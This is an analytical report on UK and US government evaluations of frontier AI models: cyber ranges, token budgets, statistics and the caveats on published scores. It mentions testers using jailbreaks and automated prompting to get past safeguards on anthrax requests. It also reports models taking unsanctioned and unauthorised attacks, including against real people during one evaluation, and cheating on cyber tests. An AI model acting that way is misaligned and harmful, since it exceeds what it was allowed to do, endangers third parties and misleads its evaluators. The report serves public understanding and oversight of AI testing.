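# Government evaluations of frontier AI models: what a published capability report can and cannot tell the public

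## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what they publish

Government evaluations of frontier AI are tests that state bodies run on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models. Most of the results available to the public come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and a small centre inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has been renamed twice. Neither can order a company to hand over a model, and neither publishes everything it finds. Their results still matter because the main alternative is what the company selling the model says about it. How far a reader can trust them depends on details seldom reported in headlines, such as which version of the model the testers had and who decided what to publish.

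### What the tests measure

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when instructed. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to repair a spreadsheet with twenty broken formulas, then count the repairs. AISI's hardest capability evaluation to date, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI told the models to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, without further guidance. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

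A *propensity evaluation* measures what a model tends to do unasked. For example, a tester might ask an assistant to sort a folder of holiday photos and check whether it also deletes files that nobody mentioned. In September 2026, AISI published a result of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

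Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model, and a *safeguard test* measures how hard they are to get round. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes one such test. AISI's testers asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

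Results from one kind of test can't replace results from another. The models in Zero Energy ran without their safeguards, so their success is evidence of what they could do for someone who had already bypassed those safeguards. It doesn't show what an ordinary subscriber could get by asking, or whether the models would attack anything without being told to.

### The British institute and the American centre

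AISI was founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its own timeline goes back to a progress report from that September, when it was still a government taskforce. In February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. The announcement, which the trade body ADS carried under the title *UK AI Security Institute established*, linked the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI remains a research organisation inside the science department and is not a regulator.

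The American counterpart started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump had begun to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

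Published estimates of AISI's budget range from about six to about eight times that of its American counterpart, and the difference seems to come from accounting. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million. The American centre receives $10 million a year, which Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts at about one-eighth of the British sum. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which raises the American total to $15 million and lowers the ratio to "almost six". The gap may widen, since AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised AISI a further £120 million in its October 2026 Budget.

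AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which would mean the centre has about thirty. The centre also had no permanent director as of November 2026. The first person appointed that year lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

Both bodies get access to unreleased models by agreement with the developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's current mandate is to "establish voluntary agreements" with companies and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI also works by voluntary agreement with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft. Developers benefit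 because AISI's testers tell them about the vulnerabilities they find, and the companies fix these, often before the public hears about them. In April 2026, AISI got access through this arrangement to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. No other government organisation outside the United States had access to it.

When no government report on a model exists, outside readers can't tell whether the developer refused access, the institute lacked the time, or someone decided against publication. They can rule out refused access only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

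AISI describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts as the day-to-day recipients of AISI's findings. The public sees a selection of the work AISI does largely for these audiences.

Other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the institutes of Japan and Singapore, work together mainly on evaluation methods. They have run joint exercises in testing AI agents and published lists of good practice. Individual members also issue their own guidance, such as Japan AISI's framework for responding to AI incidents.

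### The joint reports of 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested two models and published detailed results. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on it on 18 December. "Pre-deployment" refers only to the testing. The developers received the initial findings before each release, and the public reports came out two to four weeks after it.

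Each institute ran its own tests on its own tasks, and they compared findings, so the work was also "joint" only in a limited sense. The tests of Claude covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards; the tests of o1 covered the same areas except safeguards. Some tests were plain question-and-answer. In others the model worked as an agent: software gave it a task and a set of tools, ran each command it proposed inside a sealed environment, and returned the output, repeating until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The institutes compared each score with the best result from a few models already on sale.

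| Test | Model tested | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 32.5% | 35% |
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | o1 | 45% | 35% |
| "Cybersecurity apprentice" challenges (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 36% | 29% |
| "Cybersecurity apprentice" challenges (UK) | o1 | 46% | 46% |
| "Technical non-expert" challenges (UK) | o1 | 79% | 90% |
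| Software engineering (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 47% | 35% |

Several of these gaps are too small to be meaningful. The difference between Claude's 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of forty, and with forty tasks the standard error on a score of that size is about seven percentage points. The scoring method matters as much. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@10, which produced the 45%. The same runs give 35% when averaged over single attempts.

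In UK AISI's tests, the highest apprentice-level score among the same four models rose from 36% in November to 46% a month later, when they served as the comparison group for o1. The score rose even though both exercises used 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private, so the November figure was not a fixed property of Claude. More attempts, better agent software or a repaired task could each explain the rise, but the headline findings do not show which did.

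In biology, US AISI found that Claude performed about as well as the comparison models and mostly well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions, though it sometimes beat the experts when given bioinformatics tools. UK AISI also tested biology but said it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards without much trouble. US AISI bypassed the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals).

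In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They added that they had spent far less per task than a human worker would cost, so the scores might understate what a determined user could get. For their second report, on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version that made errors when calling tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. They made no claim about any other version of o1, including, on a strict reading, the one people were using by then.

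The two reports remain a useful standard of disclosure because they include methods sections, error bars and disclaimers. AISI's list of posts up to October 2026 includes no further joint report on an American model. The two bodies' next joint publication on a named model, in July 2026, was about Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### What has appeared since

AISI now usually publishes posts of a few pages, under its own name, on how one new model performed in one domain. It published its findings on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model, and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI is publishing faster than it did in 2024, but with a narrower scope, since a post on hacking does not cover the same model's biology capabilities or its unprompted behaviour.

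The American centre turned to comparing foreign open-weight models. This fits its mandate, which also covers "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. On 17 July 2026 CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

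Aggregate trend reports pool results from many models. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. Incident reports are the newest kind, and in them AISI reports partly on itself. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents under AISI's supervision took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this, and on 23 October published an inquiry into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

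Developers publish their own reports, called system cards, usually when they release a model. A system card covers the company's own tests and those it invited outsiders to run. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, for example, covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lists both government institutes among the outside testers.

### From access to reader

A government result reaches the public only after evaluators get access to a model, test it and score it, someone interprets the score, and the government decides to publish. All of these steps were publicly visible for Zero Energy, a test that involved five months' work on a simulated company network. It used versions of OpenAI's models without the usual guardrails, which only OpenAI could have supplied. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all twelve attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of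 $168. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who helped interpret the result, called it a significant step up but cautioned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI published the result on 1 December 2026. Many readers then learned of it through a news story such as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Five hours was the model's fastest run; the median run took about three times as long.

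## How a test result is produced

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time and completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Both numbers depend on choices the testers made before the model started work, such as how much text it could process and how many attempts it got. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* discloses most, but not all, of those choices.

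### The model and its safeguards

Developers keep changing a model until release and sometimes afterwards, saving versions called checkpoints or snapshots along the way. AISI did not say in its post which one it tested. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes an unnamed outside tester's work on an "early snapshot". The results closely match AISI's, with the first full completion of a private corporate range and a failure on an industrial one, though Anthropic says a human would need over 10 hours for the corporate range, while AISI says 20. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, reports that AISI tested two checkpoints and used the older one for the April report.

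AISI also did not say in its post whether the model's safeguards were on. This matters less for Mythos Preview than for most models, because Anthropic's classifiers for hacking misuse monitored requests without blocking them. Anthropic set them up this way because it gave access only to vetted partners who needed the model for security work. The model could still have refused some requests because of its training, and AISI did not say whether it had a version without that training.

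Evaluators measuring capability usually prefer to have safeguards off, because a refusal scores the same as a failure. A model that can solve eight tasks out of ten but refuses to attempt four of those eight scores 40%, and a reader would think it half as capable as it is. For its tests on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic therefore included a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The company then reported the highest score from any version to estimate the model's maximum capability. That maximum matters for security because safeguards can fail, as Claude's did in the 2024 tests.

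A model tested this way differs from the one customers use. Anthropic ran its slowest biological tests, which involved human experts and volunteers, on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It argued from automated tests that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model in the ways that mattered. The difference will be greater for models on general sale, where Anthropic plans to block clearly prohibited requests, such as writing a computer worm, and, in many or most cases, requests to develop exploits (working attacks on a software flaw).

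### The tasks

One of the two kinds of task AISI used is the *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, such as breaking a badly designed cipher or attacking a website. AISI sorts the exercises into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". An expert task requires about ten years of human experience, and no model could complete one before April 2025.

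A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, across several machines. To test whether a model can combine them, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network. The model's task is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to survey the network, break into a machine, steal passwords and use them to move to other machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI gave the model network access and told it to attack, so the model did not have to find its own way in from the internet.

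A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network and did not complete the range, so the failure shows little about how well the model attacks industrial controls.

### Tools, tokens and attempts

For the range, the model worked as an agent in the same kind of loop as in the 2024 tests. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the agents on The Last Ones had Kali Linux, a widely used collection of hacking tools, and additional cyber-specific software.

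The testers also had to decide when to stop the loop. AISI sets the limit in *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. The count includes everything the model reads, and an agent typically rereads the history of its work every turn. If the history is 100,000 tokens, each new command uses at least 100,000 tokens, and a budget of 100 million tokens allows roughly a thousand commands. The history would also eventually exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. AISI's software prevents this by *compaction*, in which the model summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary.

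In the April report, models got a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels of capture-the-flag, 50 million on the two harder levels, and 100 million on the ranges. A model's apprentice and expert scores therefore come from tests that differ twentyfold in token budget as well as in difficulty.

AISI gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each capture-the-flag task and ten at the range called The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also got ten full-length attempts at the range, so the comparison with those two is fair in this respect. Four older models got only five attempts each at the full budget, and AISI never ran the two oldest beyond 10 million tokens. AISI did not state how many times Mythos Preview attempted Cooling Tower.

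### Scoring

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score, because the model either produces the right flag or doesn't. The 73% is an average over attempts, so it estimates how often a single attempt at an expert task succeeds. The score would probably have been higher if AISI had used the Pass@10 measure from the American test of o1, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

Automatic scoring can make a model's score too low or too high. While testing Mythos Preview on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, Anthropic found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. A grader can also give credit when a model gets the flag in a way the test designer didn't intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its April post doesn't address this, so readers can't tell how many of the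 73% were solved without cheating.

On The Last Ones, AISI counted completed steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts finished the whole range. If each of those counts as 32 steps, they account for roughly four-fifths of the lead over Opus 4.6, and the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only a step or two more than Opus 4.6's average.

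### What three successes in ten can show

A model chooses its words partly at random, so its attempts at the same task differ, and an early choice can lead to a dead end hours later. If AISI could repeat the test forever, the share of successful attempts would settle at the model's true success rate. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate, just as ten tosses give only a rough idea of whether a coin is fair.

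A 95% confidence interval shows how rough an estimate from ten attempts is. One standard method, called exact or Clopper-Pearson, excludes every success rate that would make the observed result too unlikely. The model AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so the lower end of the interval is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and the upper end is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. These rates are about 7% and 65%. AISI's result is therefore consistent with a model that completes The Last Ones about once in fourteen attempts or one that completes it nearly two times in three.

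The 95% means that if many laboratories each ran ten attempts and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies within the one interval calculated, here 7% to 65%. They consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious and prefer either the Wilson interval (11% to 60% here) or a Bayesian one (11% to 61%). All three intervals are too wide to support a claim like "Mythos succeeds about a third of the time".

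Most published error bars come from a formula that assumes a large sample. One study tested the formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results, each with between 3 and 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula breaks down completely when a model fails every attempt. It then gives an interval of zero width, as if a handful of failures had proved that success was impossible.

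Ten failures in ten attempts do not prove that a model cannot complete a task. A model with a true success rate of 31% would still fail ten times in a row about once in forty tries (0.69^10 is about 0.025), so the exact 95% confidence interval for no successes in ten attempts is 0% to 31%. For no successes in five attempts, the upper limit is 52%. AISI did not give the number of attempts at Cooling Tower, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model's failure there rules out. The newer checkpoint later completed that range.

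The overlap between these intervals also makes it harder to compare models. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 in none of its ten. If the two models had the same true success rate, chance would still give all three successes to Mythos Preview about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that it is better than Opus 4.6 at finishing the range. The evidence that it is better than the earlier models as a group is much stronger. Six of them made a total of 40 full-length attempts and never finished, and chance would give all three successes to Mythos Preview only about once in 160 times.

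Three successes show that the model *can* complete the range, if they were genuine. They may also be enough to worry a defender, since attackers can try again. With a true success rate of only 7%, ten attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and with a rate of 30% the chance would be 97%. These figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences, as was the case in the test. On a real network, a failed attack might alert the defenders and end the campaign.

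More attempts would narrow the interval. Thirty successes in a hundred, for example, would put the true rate between about 21% and 40%. AISI has since released an open-source tool, optstop, that repeats a test until the result is precise enough.

All ten attempts were on the same network, so even a thousand more would only give a more precise success rate for that network. The interval covers variation between runs but not between different companies' networks, which is what someone responsible for a hospital's computers would want to know about. For that purpose, AISI's sample is two networks, one that the model completed and one that it didn't. Both lack features that real networks often have, such as staff and software watching for intruders.

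AISI concluded only that the model could attack at least small and weakly defended networks once it had access. It could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes that sentence correctly, but opens with the claim that AISI found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI made no such finding, because it hadn't tested the model on any hardened network.

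A related problem with the 73% is that five attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than single attempts at five different tasks. The 73% should therefore have wider error bars than the number of attempts suggests. Bowyer and colleagues found that for grouped results like these, even the standard correction to the error bars fails when the sample is small, and the version of AISI's capture-the-flag suite in the June study had only 71 tasks.

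### Why a larger budget raises the score

Mythos Preview was still making progress when its attempts at the range reached 100 million tokens. AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens, and Anthropic calls the outside tester's results a lower bound for the same reason.

Hacking involves many failed attempts. The model scans a machine, tries something, reads the error message and tries something else, and each step uses tokens. When the token budget runs out, the scorer records a failure, even if the model was one command away from the flag. A larger budget also lets the model check its work and back out of dead ends, but the extra budget helps only if the model can keep track of a long task. Older models did this badly, so until late 2025 a larger budget mostly made tests more expensive.

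AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, documents the change. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested models from before and during November 2025 on private hacking tasks, with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Older and newer models both performed better, but the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

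In AISI's data, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore raised the rate about as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but cost ten times as much. Even so, an average attempt at the 50-million limit cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate exact success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the agent software's.

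McFadyen and colleagues then checked whether the effect held outside hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. The conditions differed in whether the model was told if each answer was correct. In both, it could submit again up to 999 times, and the software compacted the model's history when it grew too long. The table compares results at each benchmark's usual budget with results at the raised budget, averaged over the models and both conditions.

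| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
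| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small because their usual budgets were already large. That does not explain HealthBench, where scores hardly moved even though the budget rose more than six-hundredfold. AISI's explanation is that compute helps where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an exploit. A model answering a medical question has no comparable way to check its answer.

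Hacking is at the other extreme. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier AISI data on ten models attempting capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had about reached the limit of its ability, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had little room left to improve.

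AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from mid-2026, compares the tokens an AI agent needs for a task with the time a skilled human would need. The two rose roughly in proportion across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task takes millions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones that most worry a security agency.

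The token budget can greatly affect a headline number. AISI estimates each model's *time horizon*, which here means the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The best models' horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours. Progress also appeared faster with the larger budget, where the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper.

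Results on The Last Ones depend heavily on the token budget. No model that AISI tested completed the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. In April, a model completed it in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. If AISI had stopped those attempts at 10 million, the model would have scored zero, and the report would have said that no AI system could complete the attack. Both scores would be correct, so readers need to know the budget to understand what a score measures.

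The best token limit depends on the purpose of the test. A high limit approximates what a well-funded attacker could do, and a low limit approximates what someone with little money could do. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking trends because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for their time horizons to be calculated. Readers need to know the limit, and ideally the score at several limits, so they can tell whether the score had levelled off or was still rising when testing stopped. But McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources of benchmark results, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, gave no token limit.

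## What a score says about the world outside the test

In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every run they completed. The score alone doesn't show whether the same models could take over a company's network. That also depends on how the network differs from the range, who is watching it, and who is using the model. AISI listed many of the differences itself, so Zero Energy is a good case for examining what a success or a failure implies.

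### The range and the results

In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers left a weak route through the network for the model to find. Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

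The simulated network has three parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Each is a separate Active Directory forest with its own Windows accounts and administrators, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity).

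The models started on a Kali Linux machine with a connection to the network but no login details. According to Help Net Security, their goal was to recover the NT hash of the research domain's built-in administrator account. An NT hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker who has it can often log in without knowing the password.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Lower end of 95% interval |
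|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – | 0% |

The last column uses the exact method described earlier for Mythos Preview. A model with a true success rate of just under 74% would succeed twelve times in a row about once in forty tries, so a perfect score on twelve runs doesn't rule that rate out. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If that run had counted as a failure, the lower end of the model's interval would have been about 62%.

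The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. They drew on cryptography and the internals of Windows. AISI found this striking and hadn't seen it in its ranges before. It matters for interpreting the result because a model can often find a planted weakness by trying a list of known techniques, whereas these models had to work out a route that nobody had prepared.

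The model's results are harder to compare with people's. Some news coverage compared the fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares passing a test with building one. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* offers a closer comparison, reporting second-hand that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. But reviewing a design is different from attacking the finished network, and the reviewers may have spent far less effort than a determined attacker would.

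### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A genuine success on a test proves that an AI model has the ability under the test's conditions, even if the model later fails. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have failed because of a small token budget, poor agent software, a badly worded instruction, a refusal or a broken machine in the test network.

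AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better agent software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve on them. According to Thesis9, AISI also accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Readers can conclude that Sol is worse than the Astra models at this task under these conditions, but not that it is incapable of the task.

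Forecasts of what models can't do have also been wrong. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, as Engadget reports, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for these models. An Elite challenge may therefore be closer to their reach than its label suggests, and the failure to solve any is not clear evidence of a limit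 on Astra's ability.

Evaluators can make a failure more informative by raising the token budget until the score stops rising, trying several kinds of agent software, or giving the model a hint at the step where it got stuck. If the model still fails with the hint, lack of ability becomes the most likely explanation. In November 2024 AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which a developer could use to argue that a system lacks offensive hacking skills. The developer would have to show that the tests cover the dangerous skills and that the testers tried hard enough to bring them out. The developer would also have to repeat the argument when better tools appear, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

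### Which way each caveat points

Zero Energy differs from a real company in at least ten respects. Some made the range easier to attack than a real company and some made it harder, so readers can't tell how much to discount the result just by counting the differences.

AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards. This weakens only conclusions about what a customer could do with the models, and how much it weakens them depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reports in *path to astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So most such attempts fail, but an attacker can make many.

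The range had automated endpoint protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. This made the test easier than an attack on a company with a good team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than fifteen hours, which would give such a team time to notice the attack and cut off the machines involved. The range also didn't penalise models for setting off alerts, and AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its earlier ranges didn't either. The Astra models therefore had no reason to avoid setting off alerts, so we can't judge from the Zero Energy runs how well they would hide if they had to.

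Two weaknesses in the Windows machines also made the range easier for the models than a fully protected and updated network. AISI turned off virtualization-based security, including Credential Guard, because it didn't work well inside a simulated network. Credential Guard isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine. The machines also lacked the security updates issued since September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. These weaknesses matter less when applying the result to a company that has left Credential Guard off or is two months behind on updates.

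The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, but they are still evidence of what the models can do once inside. That is still worrying, because real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

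Other conditions made the range harder to attack than a real network. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools or look up a recently published flaw. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given agents internet access in a hacking evaluation earlier that year because real attackers have it. Zero Energy also had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that build up in real networks. No human expert helped the models when they got stuck. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though the two together might well get further than either could alone.

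The network's small size could have made the attack harder, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search. The network was also entirely on the company's own premises, so the result is not evidence about attacks on the cloud services that most organisations now rely on to manage accounts and security.

AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The models clearly devised an attack from such a goal. It is more debatable whether they completed one "from start to finish", since the router mistake meant they did not have to break in. It is also debatable whether a network without Credential Guard is fully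 "hardened".

Headlines and summaries omit most of these distinctions, which sometimes makes the result look weaker. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes Zero Energy as a simulated attack on a "small, weakly defended company network". AISI had used that description for The Last Ones.

### From the range to real companies

Several more steps separate a model's success in a range from harm to a company. Someone has to want to attack, get hold of a sufficiently capable model, defeat or avoid its safeguards, find a way into the network, and finish before the defenders respond. AISI lists most of these as remaining barriers. The attacker then has to use administrative control to do damage, for example by stealing research or encrypting files for ransom, and Zero Energy ended before that point.

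In a companion post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh nevertheless considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

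Haigh's argument has two premises. The first is that the models can take over a network with Zero Energy's level of security, which AISI's runs support for attackers who already have a foothold. The second is that many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. Readers have to trust the NCSC on this, since it sees inside many British organisations after they have been attacked. The conclusion is modest, because "some share" would be true even if the models could compromise only one company in a thousand. It is therefore compatible with his caution about hardened organisations and his point that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

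Haigh expects attacks by AI models to be detectable, Diario TI reports, but detection only helps if defenders react in time. He told organisations to update exposed systems within hours, monitor them continuously, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This advice is worthwhile even if a company doesn't know its exact chance of being attacked by an AI model, because the measures also protect it against human attackers.

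The cost figures are perhaps the most useful part of the result for judging harm. NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. At $168 for a median run, an attacker with $17,000 could try about a hundred networks. If one in twenty resembled Zero Energy in the ways that matter, several attacks would still succeed. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that the attacker has the model without safeguards and a foothold in every network.

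### Cheating

All of this assumes that the successes were genuine. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without using the skill the task is meant to test. In a hacking test, for example, it might look up a published solution online or find the flag in a file that the test's designer forgot to delete. Cheating makes a score too high, so it weakens the claim that a model is "at least this capable".

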